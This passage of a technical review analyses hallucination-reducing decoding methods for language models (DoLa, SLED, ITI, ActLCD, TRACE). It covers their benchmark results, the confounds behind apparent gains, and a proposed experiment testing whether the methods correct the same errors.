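OLMo starts from almost the same score as LLaMA-7B but gains nothing from DoLa, so a low starting score isn't enough for DoLa to help. Pythia's gain doesn't extend to FACTOR's news text, where DoLa lowers Pythia's accuracy from 51% to 48%.

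Da Silva and colleagues propose a reason. In the models they plotted, true and false answer tokens have very low probabilities in the early layers and rise sharply at the same layer. Early-layer predictions therefore contain little information to distinguish the true answer from the false one.

The same observation could explain why all three multiple-choice scores for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and OLMo are the same to two decimal places with and without DoLa. If the early prediction is nearly flat, DoLa subtracts almost the same number from every token's log-probability, which leaves the distribution almost unchanged after the softmax. One of the six thresholds also switched the filter off, so the "best" DoLa setting for these models may be one that has no effect.

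### SLED and newer chat models

For LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues report MC1 scores of 38.92% for the unmodified model, 35.86% with DoLa and 42.23% with SLED. These scores correspond to 318, 293 and 345 correct answers out of 817, a net loss of 25 with DoLa and a net gain of 27 with SLED. SLED's gain exceeds two standard errors only if SLED changed whether the answer was correct on fewer than about 180 questions, and the paper doesn't report that count. SLED's cutoff may also have contributed to the gain, as in its combination with ITI.

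A later comparison finds much less benefit from SLED and more from DoLa. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, introduced ActLCD, which decides at each token whether to apply a layer contrast or leave the model's prediction alone. They trained the decision rule by reinforcement learning on tokens that GPT-4o had marked as hallucinated or not. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the written answers to TruthfulQA. These are the products of truth and informativeness:

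| Truth*Info | Greedy | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 40.8 | 27.5 | 44.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 | 48.4 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 37.9 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 50.5 |

DoLa raised the product of truth and informativeness by 13 to 14 points on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but lowered it by almost 8 on GLM-4. Greedy decoding was least informative on the three models that gained, at 52% to 67%, and DoLa raised their informativeness by 13 to 21 points. On Gemma, the improvement in truth alone would have raised the product by only 3.8 points, rather than 13.7.

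Short answers may explain part of this. The examples in the judge's prompt mark replies such as "No." and "notre dame" as uninformative, so a decoder that makes the model write more can raise the score without adding facts. A repetition penalty applied only to DoLa could have that effect. Still, the truth score itself rose by 7.8 points on Mistral and 7.3 on Gemma, more than sampling noise would normally produce on 817 questions. DoLa can evidently still help some recent instruction-tuned models, at least under this prompt and judge.

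The evidence against SLED is weaker than it appears in the table. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose its settings on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, and these may not suit short factual answers. SLED is very sensitive to its settings. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising the evolution rate from 2 to 3 cut GSM8K accuracy from about 57% to 37%. SLED's original tests used settings tuned for each benchmark. Those tests also covered Gemma and mixture-of-experts models (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token). ActLCD may also have had an advantage, because the prompt for labelling its training data uses TruthfulQA questions and reference answers.

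DoLa looks worse on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K for four of the five models, by up to 4.2 points, and on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, for three. It also had mixed effects when Llama recommended software packages, cutting the share of invented Python packages from 23.0% to 16.8% but raising the share of invented JavaScript packages from 11.1% to 17.4%.

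### ITI-type steering on newer models

There is less evidence on steering. REAL's average gain, described earlier, is relative to ITI, not to greedy decoding. If ITI had lowered a model's score, REAL's better choice of heads might only have recovered the loss. The TruthX tests mostly used models from the same period as LLaMA-2.

In Sun's results, ITI raised truth by 2 points and lowered informativeness by 4, the same pattern seen on LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Both changes are within the noise for a sample of 100 questions. A useful follow-up would test ITI on all 817 questions, with a wider range of strengths and with directions learned from other data.

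### When a contrast only imitates greedy search

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, NeurIPS 2025) raises a further doubt. It studied models that answer questions about images and found gains from contrastive decoding that had little to do with the contrast. The methods it examined run the model again on a damaged input and subtract the resulting predictions from the original ones. Visual contrastive decoding, for example, adds noise to the image.

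Part of the gain from visual contrastive decoding came from pushing answers toward "yes". On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, half the correct answers are "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of one set of questions. Visual contrastive decoding raised that share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, the method raised the share to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Just changing close decisions to "yes" raised accuracy on the first set to 89.6%, more than visual contrastive decoding did.

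The plausibility filter produced a second spurious gain when the baseline used sampling. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling would answer wrongly 8.8% of the time. A filter set at a tenth of the top probability removes every token below 9.12%, including "yes", so the model always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding.

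Yin and colleagues tested the filter without contrast. On three question sets they drew from GQA, a collection of questions about images, the filter raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points over plain sampling, while visual contrastive decoding raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. The filter thus accounts for nearly all the gain on two sets but only a little over half on the third, whereas the paper claims it accounts for nearly all the gains.

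Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the test to image descriptions and newer models. These are the percentages of descriptions with at least one invented object:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
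| Sampling with the filter only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On all three models, greedy decoding did best, and the filter did better without the contrast than with it. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast on LLaVA with random noise of similar size, the share of faulty descriptions fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. On yes-or-no questions, adding one constant to every decision gave 86.9% accuracy, higher than any of the three contrastive methods they tested and 1.4 points above greedy decoding. They chose the constant by trying several on the same questions, so that figure is a little too high.

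The conclusion that the contrast carries no information about hallucination is too strong for one method, which removes the most useful parts of the image from the second prediction. On LLaVA, this method raised the scores of 60.8% of the real objects the model named and 51.1% of the invented ones. This preference for real objects was too weak to make the method better than greedy decoding.

### Controls for text models

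DoLa uses the same kind of filter, but its contrast comes from an earlier layer instead of a damaged input, so the image results may not apply to it. The filter always keeps the most probable token, so adding it alone to greedy decoding doesn't change the text. It therefore can't explain a change in written answers when greedy decoding is the baseline, as in Sun's main comparison. The confound arises when a paper compares filtered decoding with unfiltered sampling.

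In multiple-choice scoring, the penalty for tokens that fail the filter can reorder the answers, even though scoring involves no sampling. A fair test there needs a baseline with the filter but no layer contrast. A test of the combined method needs that baseline for both the steered and unsteered models, because steering changes which tokens pass the filter.

On TruthfulQA, the counterpart to the bias towards "yes" is the model's readiness to decline a question. An experimenter could add a constant to the logit of the token that begins "I have no comment" and adjust it until the rejection rate matches the one under DoLa or ITI. If this gives the same Truth*Info score, the change in rejection rate is enough to explain the original gain, without any improvement in factual recall. Replacing DoLa's adjustments with random logit changes of the same typical size would test whether the content of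 the early layer matters. For steering, Li and colleagues' random directions already provide the equivalent control.

### What a missing gain means for a combined test

Even if neither method does much alone, combining them might still help, as it did with ITI and SLED on MC1.

Losing the separate gains makes it harder for the combination to help. If we take Sun's scores at face value, the model scores 59% with greedy decoding alone, 58% with DoLa and 56% with ITI. Adding the two losses predicts 55% for the pair. A positive interaction would have to add more than 4 points to that prediction to beat greedy decoding, and more than 6 to beat sampling at temperature 0.3, so a smaller one would still leave the user worse off.

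Such an interaction would also be hard to measure. Suppose DoLa changes the verdict on 20% of questions both with and without steering, and these two effects vary independently. The interaction term then has a standard error of about 6 points on 100 questions and about 2.2 points on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The full set gives an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 6 points. Detecting a 4-point interaction equally reliably would take roughly 1,900 questions.

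We would learn little from a near-zero interaction if one of the methods had barely changed the model's answers. The interaction is almost guaranteed to be zero when DoLa subtracts a flat early prediction or ITI is applied at negligible strength. Experimenters should therefore count how many answers each method changes alone before combining them. Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B look like better starting points than Llama-3-8B-Instruct because DoLa raised both truth and informativeness on them, but someone would first need to find ITI settings that help those models.

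## Whether the two kinds of method correct the same errors

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and two methods each correct 20 of them. If they correct the same questions, the pair corrects 20. If they correct entirely different questions, the pair can correct 40. If their corrections are independent, about 4 questions will be in both sets and the pair will correct about 36. A combined gain smaller than the sum of their separate gains therefore doesn't prove that the two methods correct the same errors.

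The methods also make some correct answers wrong. Suppose the model answers another 100 questions correctly and each method makes 10 of those answers wrong, reducing its net gain from 20 to 10. If the combination keeps every correction and every new error, its net gain could be as low as 0 if the methods make the same corrections but different new errors, or as high as 30 if they make different corrections but the same new errors.

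The pair may not keep every correction that each method makes alone, though. If either method alone adds 20 correct answers and the pair also adds 20, both methods may correct the same 20 questions, or they may correct different ones and the pair may keep only half of each set because the methods interfere with each other. The totals for the baseline, each method alone, and the pair are the same in both cases, but in the second, a user who could pick the right method for each question would gain 40 correct answers. Additive gains are just as ambiguous, because two methods could correct the same 20 questions alone and together correct another 20 that need both. The negative interactions between DoLa and Activation Decoding, and the mixed ones between ITI and SLED, are compatible with almost any overlap in the corrected questions.

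### Four kinds of error

A model can repeat a common falsehood, fail to recall a fact it holds, lack the fact, or decline to answer. The mechanisms of the two methods suggest what each could do about these errors:

| Error | Layer contrast | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a common falsehood | Can help if the truth gains on the falsehood between the two layers | Can help if the shift towards true answers is large enough |
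| Fails to recall a fact it holds | Can help if the fact emerges late and passes the filter | Can help if the truthful direction also favours the right fact |
| Lacks the fact | Can only change the guess | Can change the guess or turn it into a refusal |
| Declines to answer | Can favour an answer over the refusal | Can do the same, but ITI has often made refusals more common |

Each question needs two labels, one for the model's answer and one for the knowledge it encodes, because a model that repeats a myth may still encode the truth and produce it under another prompt. The definition of refusal also needs to include uninformative answers that don't explicitly decline. In *Listen to the Layers*, 16.75% of answers from Llama-3-8B with DoLa were explicit refusals, but 38.5% were uninformative, so at least a fifth were uninformative without explicitly refusing.

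*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) offers a way to tell a missing fact from a failure of recall. It tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in several ways, with eight attempts per question. A model "encodes" a fact if, given the original passage up to that point, it usually supplies the fact by completing the sentence or answering a question. It "knows" the fact if, without the passage, it usually answers all four questions about it, including two that swap subject and object. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% unless they could reason first.

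Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds at one of two tasks, while a single failure in four tasks counts against knowing it. Still, models struggled to answer the swapped questions but had no extra trouble picking the right answer from a list, so a higher multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA may not mean better recall.

There is some evidence that the distinction between facts a model lacks and facts it holds but gets wrong predicts which errors an intervention can correct. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, six times each. They counted a fact as held if the model gave it every time and as missing if it never did, and excluded the rest. Altered prompts, some with incorrect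 worked examples, then led the models to answer incorrectly on 4 to 24% of the facts they held. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9 to 51% of those errors, compared with 0.8 to 3.2% of the errors on missing facts.

The first range may be too optimistic, since another prompt caused those errors. The second probably applies to steering and layer contrast as well, because neither adds new facts. A limit on which errors are correctable can by itself make two methods overlap. If only 50 of 100 wrong answers are correctable and each method independently corrects 20 of those, the pair corrects 32, rather than the 36 expected if all 100 were correctable. If only 25 are correctable, the pair corrects 24, and the overlap looks heavy even though the methods may work in quite different ways.

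### Missing facts and failed retrieval inside the model

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the same distinction in the model's activations. Earlier research had suggested that a model answers a factual query in two steps. As the model reads the subject, feed-forward networks in the lower layers retrieve facts associated with that subject. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the fact that answers the query.

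Yu and colleagues tested a Llama-2 chat model, Pythia and GPT-J, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters, on about 80,000 fill-in prompts such as "The capital city of France is". For every wrong answer, they applied the vocabulary head to the output of each feed-forward network at the subject's last token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the fact but failed to select it. Otherwise, they counted the error as a knowledge gap.

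| Share of errors (%) | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | 22.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Failed selection | 77.9 | 69.8 | 32.7 |

The test for retrieval is easy to pass. One per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a token ranked at random and independently in each of 32 layers would have a 28% chance of reaching the top 1% at least once. Some of Llama-2's apparent selection failures may therefore be knowledge gaps. The test can also err the other way, because the vocabulary head decodes early layers poorly and may miss a fact they encode.

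To find out which components cause the errors, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embedding and kept the noise samples that made the model prefer the true answer to the false one. They swapped the outputs of single components between the noisy and original runs and measured how the preference changed. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the swap. Knowledge gaps depended mostly on feed-forward networks in the lower layers, while selection failures depended mostly on attention heads in the upper layers, just before the answer.

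ITI can change what attention heads pass on, and DoLa can amplify what the upper layers add, but neither restores a fact that the lower layers never retrieved. Both should therefore mainly correct selection failures, so some overlap is likely. Selection failures are also easier to reverse than knowledge gaps. On average across the three models, the noise reversed the preference in 55% of trials on selection failures and 14% on knowledge gaps. Since this noise carries no information about the answer, two methods could correct the same errors simply because the model was already close to the right answer.

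Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, cite this distinction as a basis for their method, which adjusts attention heads in the middle and later layers. In their baseline results, ITI raised Llama-3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests common falsehoods, but lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests ordinary recall, from 56.58% to 48.41%. ITI must therefore have turned at least 14% of the model's correct TriviaQA answers into wrong ones, and more if it corrected any wrong answers.

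### When the truth fades in the later layers

DoLa corrects a false token only if the true token's margin over it rises from m_M at the premature layer to m_N at the final layer. If the true token led at the premature layer but lost its lead by the final layer, the contrast pushes the model further towards the false token.

Steering works differently, since it corrects the token whenever its shift at the final layer is larger than the deficit. The following invented examples assume that steering raises the final margin by 1 and that DoLa runs on the unsteered model:

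| Position of the true token | m_M | m_N | DoLa's margin | Steered margin | Corrected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining, slightly behind | −2 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | Both |
| Gaining, well behind | −4 | −2 | +2 | −1 | DoLa only |
| Fading, slightly behind | +1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | Steering only |
| Far behind at both layers | −5 | −5 | Fails the filter | −4 | Neither |

The true token passes DoLa's filter in the first three rows because it trails the top token by less than 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The overlap between the two methods therefore depends on how far the true token trails in each error and how often its score rises or falls across layers.

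*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026), which is unrelated to Sun's TRACE-LD, provides evidence that a model's support for the true answer sometimes fades across its layers. Ranade applied the vocabulary head after every layer of 15 models, from Gemma-3-1B to GPT-OSS-120B, and averaged the log-probabilities of each candidate answer's tokens. The resulting curves show how the model's support for each answer changes with depth.

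One TruthfulQA question asks what personality people born in the Year of the Snake have. All 15 models end up favouring a stereotype over the true answer, which is that zodiac signs don't correlate with personality. In most of them, the true answer is ahead at some earlier point. Ranade's method recovers it in 12 of the models, using layers that range from 3 in LLaMA-13B to 31 in Qwen3-30B.

The method, TRACE, chooses a correction for each question. It takes the candidates' scores in the upper half of the network, subtracts the average at each layer, and measures in how many independent directions the scores vary:

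d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The λ_j are the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the candidates' centred scores vary together. If the scores follow the same pattern at every layer, differing only in strength or sign, d is 1, as it always is with two candidates. When d is above 1.0015, TRACE can replace the final ranking with the one from the layer where the leading candidate stands out most clearly.

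Otherwise, nine of the models combine the final scores b with a summary t of several layers, as (1 − k)b + kt, where k is 1, −1 or 0. With k = −1, the result is 2b − t, which moves away from the summary much as DoLa moves away from an early layer. With k = 1, the result moves all the way to the summary t. The remaining six models use the earliest reading when the final layer has low confidence.

TRACE raised MC1 for every model on all three benchmarks, by 12.3 points on average. When Ranade applied the combination of b and t to all the models, MC1 rose by 9.8 points on average but fell in 8 of the 45 tests. Applying the layer-replacement rule to every question lowered MC1 in 25 of the tests. These results support the claim that no single correction suits every model and question.

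But some of the gains can't come from recovered facts. The earliest reading is taken at the embedding, where each token's prediction depends only on the token before it. On HaluEval's summarisation test, which has two candidates per question, Ranade's fallback raised Phi-4-Reasoning's MC1 from 26 to 56. The ranking it used couldn't depend on the document being summarised, so the gain must reflect differences in wording between true and false summaries.

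This problem is less likely to affect the TruthfulQA results, because about 95% of the questions are handled by the layer-replacement rule, which excludes the embedding. Wording could still matter in the zodiac example, where only the true answer denies the premise. Ranade also varied the method's constants on the same 45 tests, used only multiple-choice scoring, and did not run DoLa or ITI for comparison.

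Two other papers examined individual layers. *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024) reports that disabling certain early or late attention layers reduced errors on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, while disabling middle layers did the most damage. Mistral was an exception and didn't improve when any layer was disabled. The reductions in errors support the view that late layers can do harm, and this evidence doesn't rely on applying the vocabulary head before the final layer.

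*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reports results more favorable to DoLa. It studied questions that a model answers correctly under some prompts but not others. Support for correct outputs rose steeply in the middle to later layers, whereas wrong outputs tended to form in shallower layers. The right answer reached the top rank across layers 78% of the time when the output was correct and 30% when it was wrong. DoLa could correct such errors if support for the right answer is still rising in the final layers, but it would make them worse if that support has fallen.

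### What results on individual questions show

A brief search found no table comparing the questions that DoLa or SLED corrects with those that ITI or TruthX corrects, though such data may exist. Li and colleagues broke down ITI's gains by TruthfulQA category, but found them spread across most categories with no clear pattern, which provides little evidence about whether the two kinds of method correct the same errors.

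The results closest to this question are Yu and colleagues' figures for DoLa. They had GPT-4 rephrase the questions each model had answered wrongly, then measured accuracy with DoLa. They also checked how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

| DoLa (%) | Right on rephrased errors, Natural Questions | Correct answers kept, Natural Questions | Right on rephrased errors, TruthfulQA | Correct answers kept, TruthfulQA |
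|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 27.0 | 69.6 | 43.4 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.8 | 66.5 | 46.6 | 88.4 |
| GPT-J | 16.8 | 71.7 | 37.9 | 90.0 |

The table has no score for the unmodified model on the same rephrased questions, so the accuracy on rephrased errors isn't a correction rate. If DoLa corrected 27% of Llama-2-7B-chat's errors on Natural Questions and kept 69.6% of its correct answers, the model's accuracy would rise by about 14 points from the 21.8% that Chen and colleagues measured, but they found a rise of 0.9 points. Evidently, either rephrasing a question changes many answers by itself or the two set-ups differ greatly.

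Yu and colleagues suggest that DoLa helps less on Natural Questions than on TruthfulQA because errors on Natural Questions often come from missing knowledge. But they scored Natural Questions on written answers and TruthfulQA on multiple choice, where a model can gain points by guessing, and they didn't sort either benchmark's errors by cause.

The share of correct answers kept is more useful because it comes from the original questions. It shows how many answers can change even when the net gain is small. If DoLa also turned 30.4% of the correct answers in Chen and colleagues' test into errors, it would have lost 6.6 points that way and would have needed to gain 7.5 points by correcting other answers to finish 0.9 points ahead. Across about 3,610 questions, that is roughly 270 corrections and 240 new errors.

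Even a trivial change to decoding can correct errors. In Sun's full TruthfulQA test, sampling at temperature 0.3 instead of decoding greedily corrected 61 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's roughly 318 errors (19%), even though it has no mechanism for finding the truth. It also made 53 correct answers wrong. If two methods share corrections with each other at about the same rate as each shares them with this sampling, they may have nothing in common beyond a tendency to change unstable answers.

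Which answers ITI corrects also depends on its strength. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran ITI at five strengths and found that different strengths corrected different answers. None of the five produced the right answer to "What flag is red and has a gold star?". A comparison at one strength could therefore miss corrections that ITI would make at another.

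*Theoria* (2026), a paper on proof checking, has the kind of table that is missing here. It lists, problem by problem, the errors of three checking methods with similar precision. At least one method made an error on 15 problems, but all three did so on only 2 of them. The paper concludes that combining the methods could correct 87% of the errors. That is an upper limit, because reaching it requires knowing which method to trust on each problem.

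### An experiment with four conditions

A decisive test would run the same questions with neither method, with DoLa alone, with ITI alone and with both, and publish how each answer was judged. Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B, the models suggested earlier, also suit this test because Simhi and colleagues have sorted the errors of models with these names by whether the model held the correct fact or lacked it, though the labels would need redoing for the exact versions tested.

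The experimenter would first tune each method alone and run the pair with those settings. In a second round, the experimenter would tune the two together, then run each alone with the settings chosen for the pair. Each round needs three runs, and both share one run of the unmodified model, for seven in total. Each round gives an interaction term at fixed settings. Comparing the best pair with the best single method shows whether combining them is worthwhile. All tuning would use questions kept out of the final test.

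A test for cancellation would fix the premature layer that DoLa subtracts, for example at layer 16 of 32, and compare two versions of ITI. One would steer only heads below that layer and the other only heads above it, with strengths set so that both shift the final margins equally when DoLa is off. If cancellation matters, steering the higher heads should keep more of its effect under DoLa. Moving the premature layer instead would be less informative because it also changes what DoLa does alone. A further run would let DoLa choose the layer at every token, as it usually does.

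To label the errors, the experiment would first sample the unmodified model repeatedly under separate prompts to test whether it holds each fact. Facts it gives only some of the time need their own group, since small changes probably affect them most. TruthfulQA's lists of false answers would identify common falsehoods. In every run, the judge would mark each answer as right, false or no answer, so that a refusal never counts as a correction. A person should check the verdicts on any question where they differ between conditions, because the measured overlap depends entirely on those questions.

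Suppose the unmodified model makes W errors, of which DoLa corrects A, ITI corrects B, and both correct C. The shared fraction of corrections is C/(A + B − C). If the two methods correct errors independently, C should be about AB/W. With 318 errors and 64 corrections by each method, the expected number of shared corrections is 13, with a standard deviation of about 3. Finding 20 or more would be good evidence that the methods overlap more than they would by chance. TruthfulQA is large enough to reveal fairly modest overlap in corrections, though it is too small to detect most interactions.

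Both methods may correct the same errors because those errors are easy to correct, rather than because the methods share a mechanism. To account for this, the experimenter should repeat the calculation within each kind of error and among questions with similar margins in the unmodified model. Low-temperature sampling and steering in random directions would show how much overlap arises from disturbance alone. The same calculation applies to correct answers that each method makes wrong.

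To estimate intervals for the interaction and the overlap, the program would resample the questions with replacement about 10,000 times and recompute both figures each time. It would keep all the results for a question together, to account for the methods being tested on the same questions. The middle 95% of each figure's values would give its interval.

The test needs TriviaQA and Natural Questions as well as TruthfulQA, because TruthfulQA alone would favour ITI and covers mostly common falsehoods. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues learned ITI directions from 1,000 questions from each of the first two datasets and kept about 2,400 for testing. Testing the directions from each dataset on the others would show whether ITI has a general effect on truthfulness or only reflects familiarity with one benchmark.

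If the two methods correct errors on different questions but lose many of those corrections when they run together, choosing between their answers may be better than merging the methods. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues did something similar with ITI by training a small network to pick among the answers ITI gave at five strengths, or to decline to answer. On Natural Questions, this raised LLaMA-2-7B-chat's score to 38.8, compared with 31.7 for the best single strength and 29.2 for the unmodified model. The score is the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, and it counts refusals as truthful, so some of the gain may come from declining more often.
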